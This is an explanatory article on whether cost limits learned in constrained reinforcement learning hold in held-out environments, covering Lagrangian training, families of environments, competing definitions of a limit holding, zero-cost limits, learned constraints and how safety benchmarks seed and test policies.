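# Do cost limits learned in constrained reinforcement learning hold in held-out environments?

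## Constrained reinforcement learning, cost limits and families of environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs whenever it does something its designers count as unsafe, and a limit on how much cost the agent may accumulate on average. Researchers have applied the idea to robots, self-driving cars and insulin dosing, mostly in simulation. If training goes well, the agent meets the limit in the environments where it trained. It is then used in other environments, such as a different building or road, or with a different patient. The basic method does not guarantee that the agent will meet the limit there, so researchers have to study whether it does through theory and measurement.

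Suppose a small robot has to cross a floor to reach a goal, and circles on the floor mark hazards. Each step inside a hazard costs 1, every other step costs 0, and an episode (one complete run) lasts 1,000 steps. The designer sets the limit at 25, so the robot may average no more than 25 steps per episode in hazards, or 2.5% of its time. These numbers come from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei built at OpenAI. The simulator outputs the cost at each step but doesn't include a limit, so the designer has to choose one.

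### The constrained Markov decision process

The mathematical model underneath is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It has the following parts, given here with the robot's version of each:

- states $s$: the robot's position and speed, and where the goal lies;
- actions $a$: how hard to turn and how hard to push forward;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the physics, which fixes the chance of each next state after an action;
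- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a reward $R$: progress towards the goal;
- a cost $C$: 1 inside a hazard, 0 outside;
- a limit $d$: 25.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The total reward and total cost of an episode vary with the starting state, the physics and the random choices in the policy itself. Averaging over all of these gives the expected return $J(\pi)$ and, for an episode of $T$ steps, the expected episode cost

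$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states essentially this problem, allowing for several costs with a limit on each, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. Both papers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that sat in a hazard for a whole 1,000-step episode would have a total cost of just under 100, instead of 1,000. Ray and colleagues use the plain sum, which has the advantage that a limit of 25 allows 25 steps in a hazard.

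The constraint applies to the average cost across episodes, so a robot with cost 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists other kinds of constraint, such as a minimum probability that an episode stays within the limit.

Instead of setting a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. But Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly.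 In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. For the robot, a tempting policy cuts straight through the hazards. The limit only matters where such a policy exists, because otherwise ordinary reward maximisation already solves the problem.

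Ray and colleagues acknowledge the older worry that an agent can meet its cost limit perfectly and still be unsafe if the designer wrote the wrong cost function. Whether a limit carries over to new environments is a separate question, which arises even when the cost function is correct.

### How training enforces the limit

The commonest technique is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

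$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works as a price on cost. Training alternates between two steps. First, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on a modified reward, $R - \lambda C$, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out. Then the program measures the average episode cost $\hat{J}_C$ over the latest batch of episodes and updates the price:

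$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$. A batch in which the robot averages 65 steps in hazards raises $\lambda$ by 0.4, and a batch averaging 15 lowers it by 0.1. The multiplier rises while measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Trust-region methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, instead keep each update to the policy small and choose it so that the predicted cost stays within $d$, with a proven bound on how far a single update can overshoot.

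The right multiplier for the cost penalty varies considerably between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return. It was 1 in a task called DarkRoom, 10 in a navigation task with a simulated car and 30 in a similar task with a simpler robot. Some of this variation may only reflect different reward scales, but it shows why designers prefer to fix the cost limit and let the multiplier adjust.

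The method steers cost towards the limit, not towards zero. When the robot's cost drops below 25, $\lambda$ falls, which reduces the penalty for hazards until shortcuts through them are worth taking again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats $d$ as the setpoint of a control system, like the temperature set on a thermostat. On a task where shortcuts increase reward, a policy trained this way will therefore tend to finish training with an expected cost close to 25, and slightly denser hazards in a new environment could push it over the limit.

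The multiplier adjusts in response to cost measured in the training environments, and it stops adjusting when training ends. A frozen policy, one that no longer learns, acts without the multiplier, so if cost rises in a new environment, no penalty increases to bring it back down.

### Families of environments

The model so far describes a single environment, with one set of physics and one arrangement of hazards. Describing several environments requires a context $z$, which contains everything that distinguishes one environment from another. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the context as a hidden, unchanging parameter that shapes an environment's dynamics and rewards. Its motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang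 and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version of this model as a shared framework for research on how trained agents perform in unfamiliar environments. In that version, the context can change only between episodes.

For the robot, $z$ might include the position of every hazard and the friction of the floor. For a self-driving car, it would include the city, the weather and the road surface. For an insulin-dosing agent, it is the patient, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption rate determine how blood glucose responds to a dose. A single fixed environment is a family with one member.

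Each $z$ gives a complete constrained decision process, with its own transitions, starting states, reward and cost. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, write the family in this way and note that quantities like friction and joint damping vary continuously, so that the family is usually infinite. A probability distribution $p(z)$ describes how often each member turns up. The expected episode cost of policy $\pi$ in one environment is

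$$J_C(\pi, z) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_z(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; z\right],$$

and its average across the family is

$$\bar{J}_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\bigl[J_C(\pi, z)\bigr].$$

A robot's average cost across a family of environments can differ greatly from its expected cost in a single environment. Suppose four floors in five are fairly open and the robot's expected cost on each of them is 10, while the fifth is crowded and its expected cost there is 80. The average across the family is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 80 = 24$, just inside the limit, but the expected cost on every crowded floor is more than three times the limit. Whether the robot keeps the limit depends on whether the designer meant it to apply to the average or to each floor.

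Published papers often write $J_C(\pi)$ both for the cost in a single environment and for the average cost across a family. This notation is valid for a family because, as Kirk and colleagues show, one can always fold the context into the state by treating the pair $(s, z)$ as a single larger state and the draw of $z$ as part of the random start. The whole family then becomes one decision process, and the ordinary constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ applies to the average across the family. In Safety Gym, the simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the cost that Ray and colleagues compare with 25 is already an average over layouts. A team that trains on one fixed layout $z_0$ and writes the same formula is reporting $J_C(\pi, z_0)$. To know which quantity a paper means, a reader has to find out what the simulator redraws between episodes. The abbreviation CMDP doesn't resolve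 the ambiguity, because the "C" stands for "constrained" in one literature and "contextual" in the other.

An agent can observe some contexts directly but not others. The Safety Gym robot has simulated range sensors that detect nearby hazards, so a policy can steer around a hazard on a floor it never trained on. The sensors don't measure friction, so the robot can infer it only from its own slipping. The problem is harder in the diabetes simulator used in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), where the physiological parameters that make patients differ are all hidden from the agent, which works from glucose readings, insulin on board and meal history.

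A good policy for one environment in a family can break the limit in another, and sometimes no policy can meet the limit in all of them. For example, if the robot starts in the middle of a hazard so wide that the quickest way out takes 40 steps, every policy exceeds the limit of 25 on that floor, regardless of training. Ni and Kamgarpour exclude such cases by assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin in every environment of the family. Theorems about safety across environments often need a similar assumption, but a tester who finds a violation may not know whether the assumption held.

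It is hard to measure how similar two environments are. Ni and Kamgarpour define the distance between two environments as the largest of the differences in their rewards, costs, starting distributions and transitions. Shifting one hazard by a centimetre puts two floors a distance of 1 apart, because a few spots cost 1 on one floor and 0 on the other, yet the robot's expected cost would probably hardly change. Environments that are close by this measure do give similar costs over a short episode, but so may environments that are far apart.

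Finally, an agent may be trained on one distribution of environments and used on another. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines separate distributions over training and test contexts, which may vary in gravity or friction, for example. If the two distributions are the same, new environments are further draws from the training distribution. Average cost can rise when they differ, even if the policy's cost on each floor is unchanged, just because crowded floors have become more common.

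### Three questions about safety

Researchers use "safe" for at least three properties of a constrained agent, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence of another.

Safety during learning, or safe exploration, concerns every policy produced during training. Xu and colleagues require each successive policy $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ to respect the limit, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also requires safety throughout all learning episodes. This matters when the agent learns on real hardware. Stooke and colleagues show that under plain Lagrangian training, cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it, because the multiplier adds up past violations and so peaks about a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Even a training run that keeps to the limit on average involves many unsafe steps. At 25 unsafe steps per episode, the 10 million training steps that Ray and colleagues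 gave their simpler robots would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

The safety of the frozen policy in its training environment depends only on the last policy, $\pi_K$, so violations during training do not count against it. Xu and colleagues call this safe deployment and treat it as the default meaning of safe reinforcement learning. The Lagrangian method looks much better on this measure. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that one Lagrangian algorithm finished with an average excess over the cost limit equal to 2.6% of its unconstrained counterpart's.

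Safety of the frozen policy elsewhere depends on $J_C(\pi_K, z)$ in held-out environments, which nobody used to train the policy or choose its settings. Whether learned cost limits hold in new environments depends only on this property. Kirk and colleagues call the setting zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training and no advance data from the test environments. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, as in the work of Ni and Kamgarpour, faces the problem of safe exploration again, this time in the real world.

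A natural measure of the change is the generalisation gap, which for cost is the frozen policy's cost in held-out environments minus its cost in the training environments. However, the gap doesn't show whether the policy meets the limit or does its task. A policy that averages a cost of 60 in both sets of environments has a gap of zero but breaks the limit in both. A robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves also has a gap of zero, and it incurs no cost, but it doesn't do its task. An evaluation therefore also has to compare the cost itself with $d$ and report the reward.

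Kwon and colleagues describe the guarantees of constrained training as "distribution-dependent". In their simulator, policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on unseen patients. The mathematics gives no reason to expect constraints met in training to hold in a new environment. The bound behind CPO, for instance, only relates the costs of two policies in the same environment.

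## What it can mean for a cost limit to hold in unseen environments

Researchers who report that a policy keeps its cost limit in unseen environments can mean at least six different things. Suppose a tester runs a frozen robot policy in 100 environments, with many episodes in each, and the limit is 25. The robot's mean episode cost is 5 in 90 of the environments and 180 in the other 10. The average over all 100 is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 180 = 22.5$, which meets the limit, even though the mean cost in 10 of the environments is about seven times the limit.

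### Six claims about one limit

$G$ is the cost of a single episode, and $q$ is the share of failures the designer will tolerate, such as 10%. As before, $J_C(\pi, z)$ is the expected episode cost in environment $z$, and $p(z)$ is the environment distribution. For the last column of the table, we assume the 100 environments are the whole distribution and are equally likely.

| Claim | Formula | In the example, with $d = 25$ |
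|---|---|---|
| (a) Mean cost in one environment $z_0$ is within the limit | $J_C(\pi, z_0) \le d$ | True in 90 environments, false in 10 |
| (b) Mean cost, averaged over the environment distribution, is within the limit | $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[J_C(\pi, z)] \le d$ | True (22.5) |
| (c) At most a share $q$ of environments have mean cost above the limit | $\Pr_{z \sim p}[J_C(\pi, z) > d] \le q$ | True for $q$ = 10%, false for 5% |
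| (d) At most a share $q$ of episodes exceed the limit | $\Pr_{z \sim p,\, \pi}[G > d] \le q$ | The mean costs don't settle it |
| (e) Every environment in a set $Z$ has mean cost within the limit | $J_C(\pi, z) \le d$ for all $z \in Z$ | False for the set of all 100 |
| (f) The average over the worst share $q$ is within the limit | $\mathrm{CVaR}_q \le d$ | False for $q$ = 10% (at least 180) |

Claim (d) is undecided because the mean cost in an environment doesn't show how cost varies between episodes. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1, and the mean cost per episode is 5 in each of the 90 easy environments and 180 in each hard one. If every episode in the easy environments costs 5, and each hard environment mixes episodes costing 25 with a few costing 1,000, only 1.6% of all episodes exceed the limit. If the easy environments instead mix episodes costing 0 with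 episodes costing 26, and every episode in the hard ones costs 180, 27% do.

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study claim (d) as a training constraint in a single environment. They explain that most methods constrain the mean instead because expected cost is a sum of one-step contributions, so if the transition probabilities are known, the constrained problem becomes a linear program that standard software can solve. The probability of exceeding a limit isn't such a sum, because whether the next unsafe step takes the robot past 25 depends on how many it has already taken. Lu and Yi therefore track how much of the limit remains at each step and let the policy depend on it.

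The quantity in claim (f) is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that came into reinforcement learning from finance. For a random cost $X$ with quantile function $F^{-1}$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X) = \frac{1}{q} \int_{1-q}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

With $q$ = 10%, this is the average of the highest tenth of costs. $X$ can be the cost of an episode or the mean cost of an environment, which gives two versions of the claim. In the example, the worst tenth of environments average exactly 180, and the worst tenth of episodes average at least 180.

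In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined whether a cost limit holds in individual episodes. They tested policies from five standard constrained algorithms on navigation tasks with a limit of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaging the ten highest-cost episodes. On PointGoal1, CPO's mean cost over three training runs was 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO also earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three highest-scoring algorithms, which broke the limit with mean costs of 47 to 52. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the worst tenth averaged between 110 and 455. Because each layout appeared only once, these figures don't show how much of the high costs came from hard layouts and how much from chance. Separating the two would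 require repeated episodes in the same layout.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tail down to the limit by training with stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the tail. On PointGoal1, the reward fell towards zero while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail down to the limit without losing the reward. They suggest that a policy can control its tail only where it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If so, current methods may be unable to satisfy claim (f) on some tasks, even in the training environments.

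### Which claims imply which

Claim (e) is the strongest claim about mean costs, provided that $Z$ includes every environment the distribution can produce. If no environment has a mean cost above 25, then the worst tenth of environments average at most 25, which is the environment version of (f). This version implies (b) and (c), because the average over all environments can't exceed the average over the worst tenth, and if more than a tenth of environments had mean costs above 25, the worst tenth would average more than 25.

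The episode version of (f) is stronger than the environment version for the same $q$, because averaging the episodes within each environment can only make extreme values less extreme. The episode version therefore implies (b) and (c), and by the same reasoning about the worst tenth, it also implies (d).

Most of the other implications one might expect are false, as small examples show:

- A good average doesn't limit how many environments fail. If 90 environments have a mean cost of 27 and 10 have a mean cost of 0, the average is 24.3, and nine environments in ten exceed the limit.
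- A small share of failing environments doesn't guarantee a good average. If 95 environments have a mean cost of 0 and 5 have a mean cost of 600, only 5% fail, but the average is 30.
- Keeping the mean within the limit in every environment doesn't keep most episodes within it. If half the episodes in each environment cost 0 and half cost 40, every environment has a mean of 20, and half of all episodes exceed 25.
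- Keeping most episodes within the limit doesn't keep any environment's mean within it. If 95% of episodes in each environment cost 0 and 5% cost 1,000, every environment has a mean of 50.

Claim (a) concerns only $z_0$, the environment where the tester measured the cost. It follows from (e) if $z_0$ belongs to the set, but not from any claim about averages or shares, and none of the other claims follows from it. In the example, a tester who picked one environment at random would have a 90% chance of finding a mean cost of 5 and a 10% chance of finding 180. Likewise, if $Z$ is a list of 20 held-out layouts, a policy that meets the limit on all 20 may still exceed it on others. Extending the result to other layouts requires an assumption about how the tester drew the 20, along with a confidence bound.

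By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative and averages $m$ can exceed $d$ in at most $m/d$ of cases. For an average of 22.5 and a limit of 25, that bound is 90%, which is almost no assurance. To guarantee through the average alone that at most 10% of episodes exceed 25, the designer would need an average of 2.5 or less.

The claims also differ in whether they still hold when hard environments become more common. In the example, the average passes 25 once the share of hard environments rises from 10% to about 11.4%, so a limit that held in testing can fail after a small shift. Claim (c) with $q$ = 10% fails as soon as the share goes above 10%. A policy that satisfies (e) on every possible environment is unaffected, because no mixture of environments with means below 25 can average more than 25. Some researchers therefore train against the worst environment instead of the average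 one, although that is a harder problem.

### Whether the limit should be zero

Much of this ambiguity disappears if the limit is zero. Cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if episodes have zero cost with probability one. Claims (b) and (f) are then equivalent to (e) on all environments, except for a set of probability zero, and they imply (c) and (d) for any $q$.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for a zero limit on other grounds. Where any unsafe event is a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of it. A limit of 25 on expected collisions would permit collisions that the designer wants to rule out. They add that using a positive limit confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting, since researchers end up tuning the limit for each task until the results look reasonable.

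Their experiments give some support to this second point. They compared existing algorithms trained with a cost limit of 15 to the same algorithms trained with a limit of zero. On the easier tasks, the policies with the higher limit used the extra allowance and were significantly less safe, in line with that limit, but did not gain substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, reward was modestly higher and safety was clearly worse. One would expect these results from methods that steer cost towards the limit.

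The argument for positive limits starts with costs that are tolerable in moderation, such as wear or energy use. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for such costs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. A limit of zero would make no sense here, and the battery's charge determines the right limit. But the example doesn't support a limit on the mean. A car that uses 80% of its charge on half its trips and needs 110% on the other half averages 95%, yet runs out of charge on half its trips. Its owner needs claim (d) with a small $q$.

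Another argument for positive limits is that a limit of zero is often unattainable. Wagner and colleagues measured the share of episodes with no unsafe steps. Their method, which requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cut in cost, reached 98% or more on three tasks, but only 66% to 79% on the four harder ones, which involve pushing a box or reaching goals among many hazards. The algorithms with the highest shares on those four tasks, between 84% and 93%, all earned negative reward. None of these policies meets a zero limit even during training, so they can't continue to meet it in new environments. If a family of environments includes even one start inside a hazard, no policy can meet a zero limit across that family.

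A zero limit also interferes with the Lagrangian method. Measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall. Wagner and colleagues note that results are then very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, which means the designer must again guess the right penalty.

There is a middle course, which is to choose a small positive limit that has a meaning as a probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of safety constraint and use the inequality

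$$\Pr[\text{at least one unsafe step}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea through its cost function. For an episode of $T+1$ states and a tolerated probability $\delta$, each unsafe state has cost $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. The total cost is the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so keeping its expected value at or below zero keeps the chance of an unsafe episode at or below $\delta$. This result holds exactly without discounting, and approximately when later steps are discounted slightly.

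When unsafe steps come in long runs, a limit on their mean number per episode is a crude way to control how often something goes wrong, because it can rule out policies that rarely enter a hazard. Suppose a robot enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and spends 100 steps there each time. It easily meets the target of unsafe steps in at most 5% of episodes, but it averages 1 unsafe step per episode, 20 times the limit of 0.05, so training would rule out its policy.

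### New limits in a familiar environment

Researchers also speak of constraints generalising when the limit changes but the environment stays the same. They want a single policy that can meet a limit of 10 or 40 on request, without retraining. They call this "zero-shot" adaptation, and Kirk and colleagues use the same term for unfamiliar environments.

The usual approach learns from recorded episodes. The standard example, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), is a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded action from the recent history and the total reward and cost that the agent accumulated over the rest of the episode. At test time, the user enters a target reward and a target cost, and after each step the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. The cost input is therefore the amount of cost still allowed, but the method does not force the policy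 to stay within it.

*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Goal-Assisted Stitching, which tries to make the target more reliable by first estimating which combinations of reward and cost are achievable from the current state. The paper compares this method with CDT at limits from 10% to 90% of each task's maximum cost. It reports that Goal-Assisted Stitching stayed below the limit throughout, while CDT exceeded it in some cases, mostly when the limit was under 30% of the maximum. Averaged over limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on eight tasks, CDT's cost was 1.12 times the limit and Goal-Assisted Stitching's was 0.67 times.

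*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several limits at once. In its main test, a simulated drone flies in a circle with separate limits on collisions, flying too fast and flying too slowly. The paper measures how far each new combination of limits lies from the nearest combination in training, and sorts the new combinations into slight, moderate and severe shifts. Halving every limit, for example, gives a distance of at most 0.5. The paper's policy kept all three costs within their limits in every group, while the other methods' violations grew with distance. But even in a severe shift, only the three limits given to the policy change. The drone, the physics and the task stay the same, so the result is no evidence about new environments.

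Even in familiar environments, the cost target may have almost no effect. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained CDT on 15 tasks and ran every trained model at several cost targets, with three training seeds and 100 episodes per setting. The table gives the mean cost for four of the tasks, all with a limit of 25.

| Task | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target 15 | Target 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
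| CarGoal1 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 30.3 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| PointButton1 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 104.4 | 101.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 32.2 |

On CarGoal1, the actual cost stayed between 37.8 and 40.9 whatever the target, and it was highest at the lowest target. The policy exceeded the limit at every target on all eight tasks that involve reaching goals or pressing buttons. Lowering the target worked on the circling tasks and on five running and swimming tasks with speed limits. On PointCircle2, for instance, the policy exceeded the limit with a target of 25 but stayed within it with a target of 15.

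Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to the recorded data, which contain safe episodes with lower reward but none that combine high reward with such low cost. When they retrained CDT on a selection of mostly safe episodes, its cost on CarGoal1 fell to 6.8 and its reward fell from about 26 to 7.5. Liu and colleagues tested GAS on 12 tasks, all of which involve running or circling, so their experiments don't show whether GAS would respond to the target on goal and button tasks, where CDT did not.

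A cost target that works could still help indirectly in new environments. A designer who expected cost to rise after deployment could set the target to 15 when the real limit is 25, leaving a margin of 10. This would not have helped on CarGoal1.

### Cost functions learned from demonstrations

In a third line of work, researchers transfer the cost function rather than a trained policy. They infer what counts as unsafe from expert behaviour, then use the inferred cost function to train new agents on other tasks. This therefore doesn't test whether an already trained policy stays within its cost limit in a new environment.

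*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, by Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), describes one such method. A decision tree learns the ranges of speed, acceleration and distance to hazards that occur in the demonstrations. Each step outside those ranges has a cost of 1. The researchers learned rules from one robot and task, used them to train a new policy on another, and measured the true cost, averaged over 10 runs.

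The rules transferred poorly between tasks. On the box-pushing task, a simple robot had a true cost of 26.2 with rules learned on that task and 54.5 with rules learned from reaching goals. Rules from the pushing task cut the goal-reaching robot's cost from 27.9 to 4.5, but they also made it nearly useless, cutting its reward from 13.9 to 0.5. Baert and colleagues conclude that rules from the goal task are too lenient for pushing and that rules from the pushing task are too strict for reaching goals. The rules transferred better between robots doing the same task, though a simple robot using rules learned from a car-like one still had a cost of 41.0.

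A learned constraint can be too strict because a single task shows only a small part of what is safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers constraints by looking for behaviour that would have earned the expert more reward but that the expert avoided. With one task, this method can forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do. A kitchen robot trained only on demonstrations of making toast might treat the sink as off limits. Demonstrations of several tasks in the same kitchen narrow the constraint to what all of them avoid. The single-task version also learns the cost limit, by setting it to the expert's own cost.

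Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which demonstrations identify the true cost function up to scale. There must be as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, no policy can be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning more reward. A grid of 100 positions with 4 possible moves at each would need 400 such experts, and Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic. Their analysis also assumes that only the reward changes between tasks, while the physics and the safety constraint stay the same.

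## Random seeds, randomised layouts and held-out environments in safety benchmarks

A seed is the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random numbers a program uses to train or test agents. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so researchers can repeat a run exactly. Papers on constrained reinforcement learning often report averages over "five seeds", which usually means that the researchers trained five policies. Readers can't tell from this how many environments the policies were tested in.

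### Three sources of randomness

For the robot that crosses a floor, chance enters in three places:

- The training seed fixes the initial weights of the neural network and the random actions that the robot tries while learning. Two training seeds give two different policies.
- The environment seed fixes one floor, including where the hazards lie.
- Randomness inside an episode covers whatever is still open once the policy and the floor are fixed. Many policies choose their actions partly at random. In Safety Gym's Goal task, the simulator also moves the goal to a random new place whenever the robot reaches it, while the rest of the layout stays the same.

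If a tester trains five policies with different training seeds and runs them all on the same 100 floors, the differences between their average costs show how reliably the algorithm produces a policy that meets the limit. Running one frozen policy on 100 floors, with many episodes on each, shows how much the average cost depends on the floor. Repeating one policy on one floor isolates the randomness within an episode, and the average cost over those repeats estimates $J_C(\pi, z)$.

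For a single policy, the variance of the episode cost $G$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_z\bigl(J_C(\pi, z)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid z)\bigr].$$

The first part of the variance comes from differences between floors and the second from chance on a given floor. In the earlier example, with mean costs of 5 in 90 environments and 180 in the other 10, the first part is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 175^2 \approx 2{,}756$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 52. Two episodes per floor are enough to separate the two parts, because the covariance between their costs across floors estimates the first part.

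In many programs, a single number sets all three kinds of randomness, so changing "the seed" changes all three at once. The word "environment" is also ambiguous. The 18 constrained "environments" of Ray and colleagues are 18 tasks, each with an unlimited number of layouts. If "environment" means one fully specified world, each task is a family of environments.

### How the main benchmarks test policies

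Several benchmarks followed Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it on newer software and added robots and tasks. The same group at Peking University produced *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a library of constrained algorithms that they tested on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) offers 16 tasks for four simulated robots. DSRL, released in 2023, is a suite for offline learning, in which researchers train a policy on recorded episodes and then test it in the simulator that produced them. Its simulators include Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and a driving simulator.

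| Benchmark | Layouts | Layouts reserved for testing | Training seeds | Test episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | New every episode | None | 3 | None separate from training | 25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | New every episode in navigation tasks, nearly fixed in velocity tasks | None | At least 3 | 10 "evaluation iterations" | 25 |
| OmniSafe | As in Safety-Gymnasium | None | 5 | 10 "assessment iterations" | 25 in most tests |
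| Bullet-Safety-Gym | New every episode | None | 4 | Number not stated | 25, 10 or 0.2, by task |
| DSRL | As in the original simulators | None | 3 | 20 | Three limits per task |

Cost limits aren't comparable between tasks. Bullet-Safety-Gym sets a limit of 0.2 for tasks in which the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. If touching a bomb adds a cost of 1, the robot may touch one bomb every five episodes on average. OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* uses a limit of 1 for algorithms that learn a model of the simulator.

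Safety Gym's published results come from the end of training, while the policy is still exploring. For the simpler robots, each training batch has 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Gronauer measures cost after training, with the exploration noise switched off. CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all of Safety Gym's tasks, where the noise was constant, but Gronauer was able to meet the limit with CPO by gradually reducing the noise during training. Because noise can change the measured cost, a test should use the version of the policy that will be deployed.

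Ten test episodes can give a misleading average when costs are as uneven as those Tetteh and Fleming found for CPO on PointGoal1. If a policy's average cost is 19 and its worst tenth of episodes average 139, ten episodes would include none from the worst tenth about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and the measured cost would then average about 6. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) used 100 episodes after training, which makes missing the worst tenth very unlikely, but they trained only three policies per task. The curves in *Benchmarks* from FSRL, another library of constrained algorithms, also average over three seeds.

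With so few runs and episodes, whether an algorithm appears to meet its cost limit can depend on whose code a researcher uses. PPO-Lagrangian applies the Lagrangian method to a standard algorithm called PPO. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, Ji and colleagues measured a cost of 37.6 with their own implementation and about 19 with the one that accompanied Safety Gym. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives 25.8. The first figure is well above the limit, the second is well below it and the third is slightly above it.

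The "±" figures beside such averages are also hard to interpret. OmniSafe's table lists the cost of the algorithm FOCOPS as 37.9 ± 111.8 on PointGoal2 and that of CPO as 40.0 ± 4.5 on PointButton1. Costs are never negative, so the standard deviation of five costs that average 37.9 can't be more than about 85. The 111.8 therefore can't be the spread between five training runs, and is probably the spread between individual episodes. The 4.5 is small enough that it probably is the spread between runs. The column seems to mix these two quantities, and neither shows how much cost varies between layouts.

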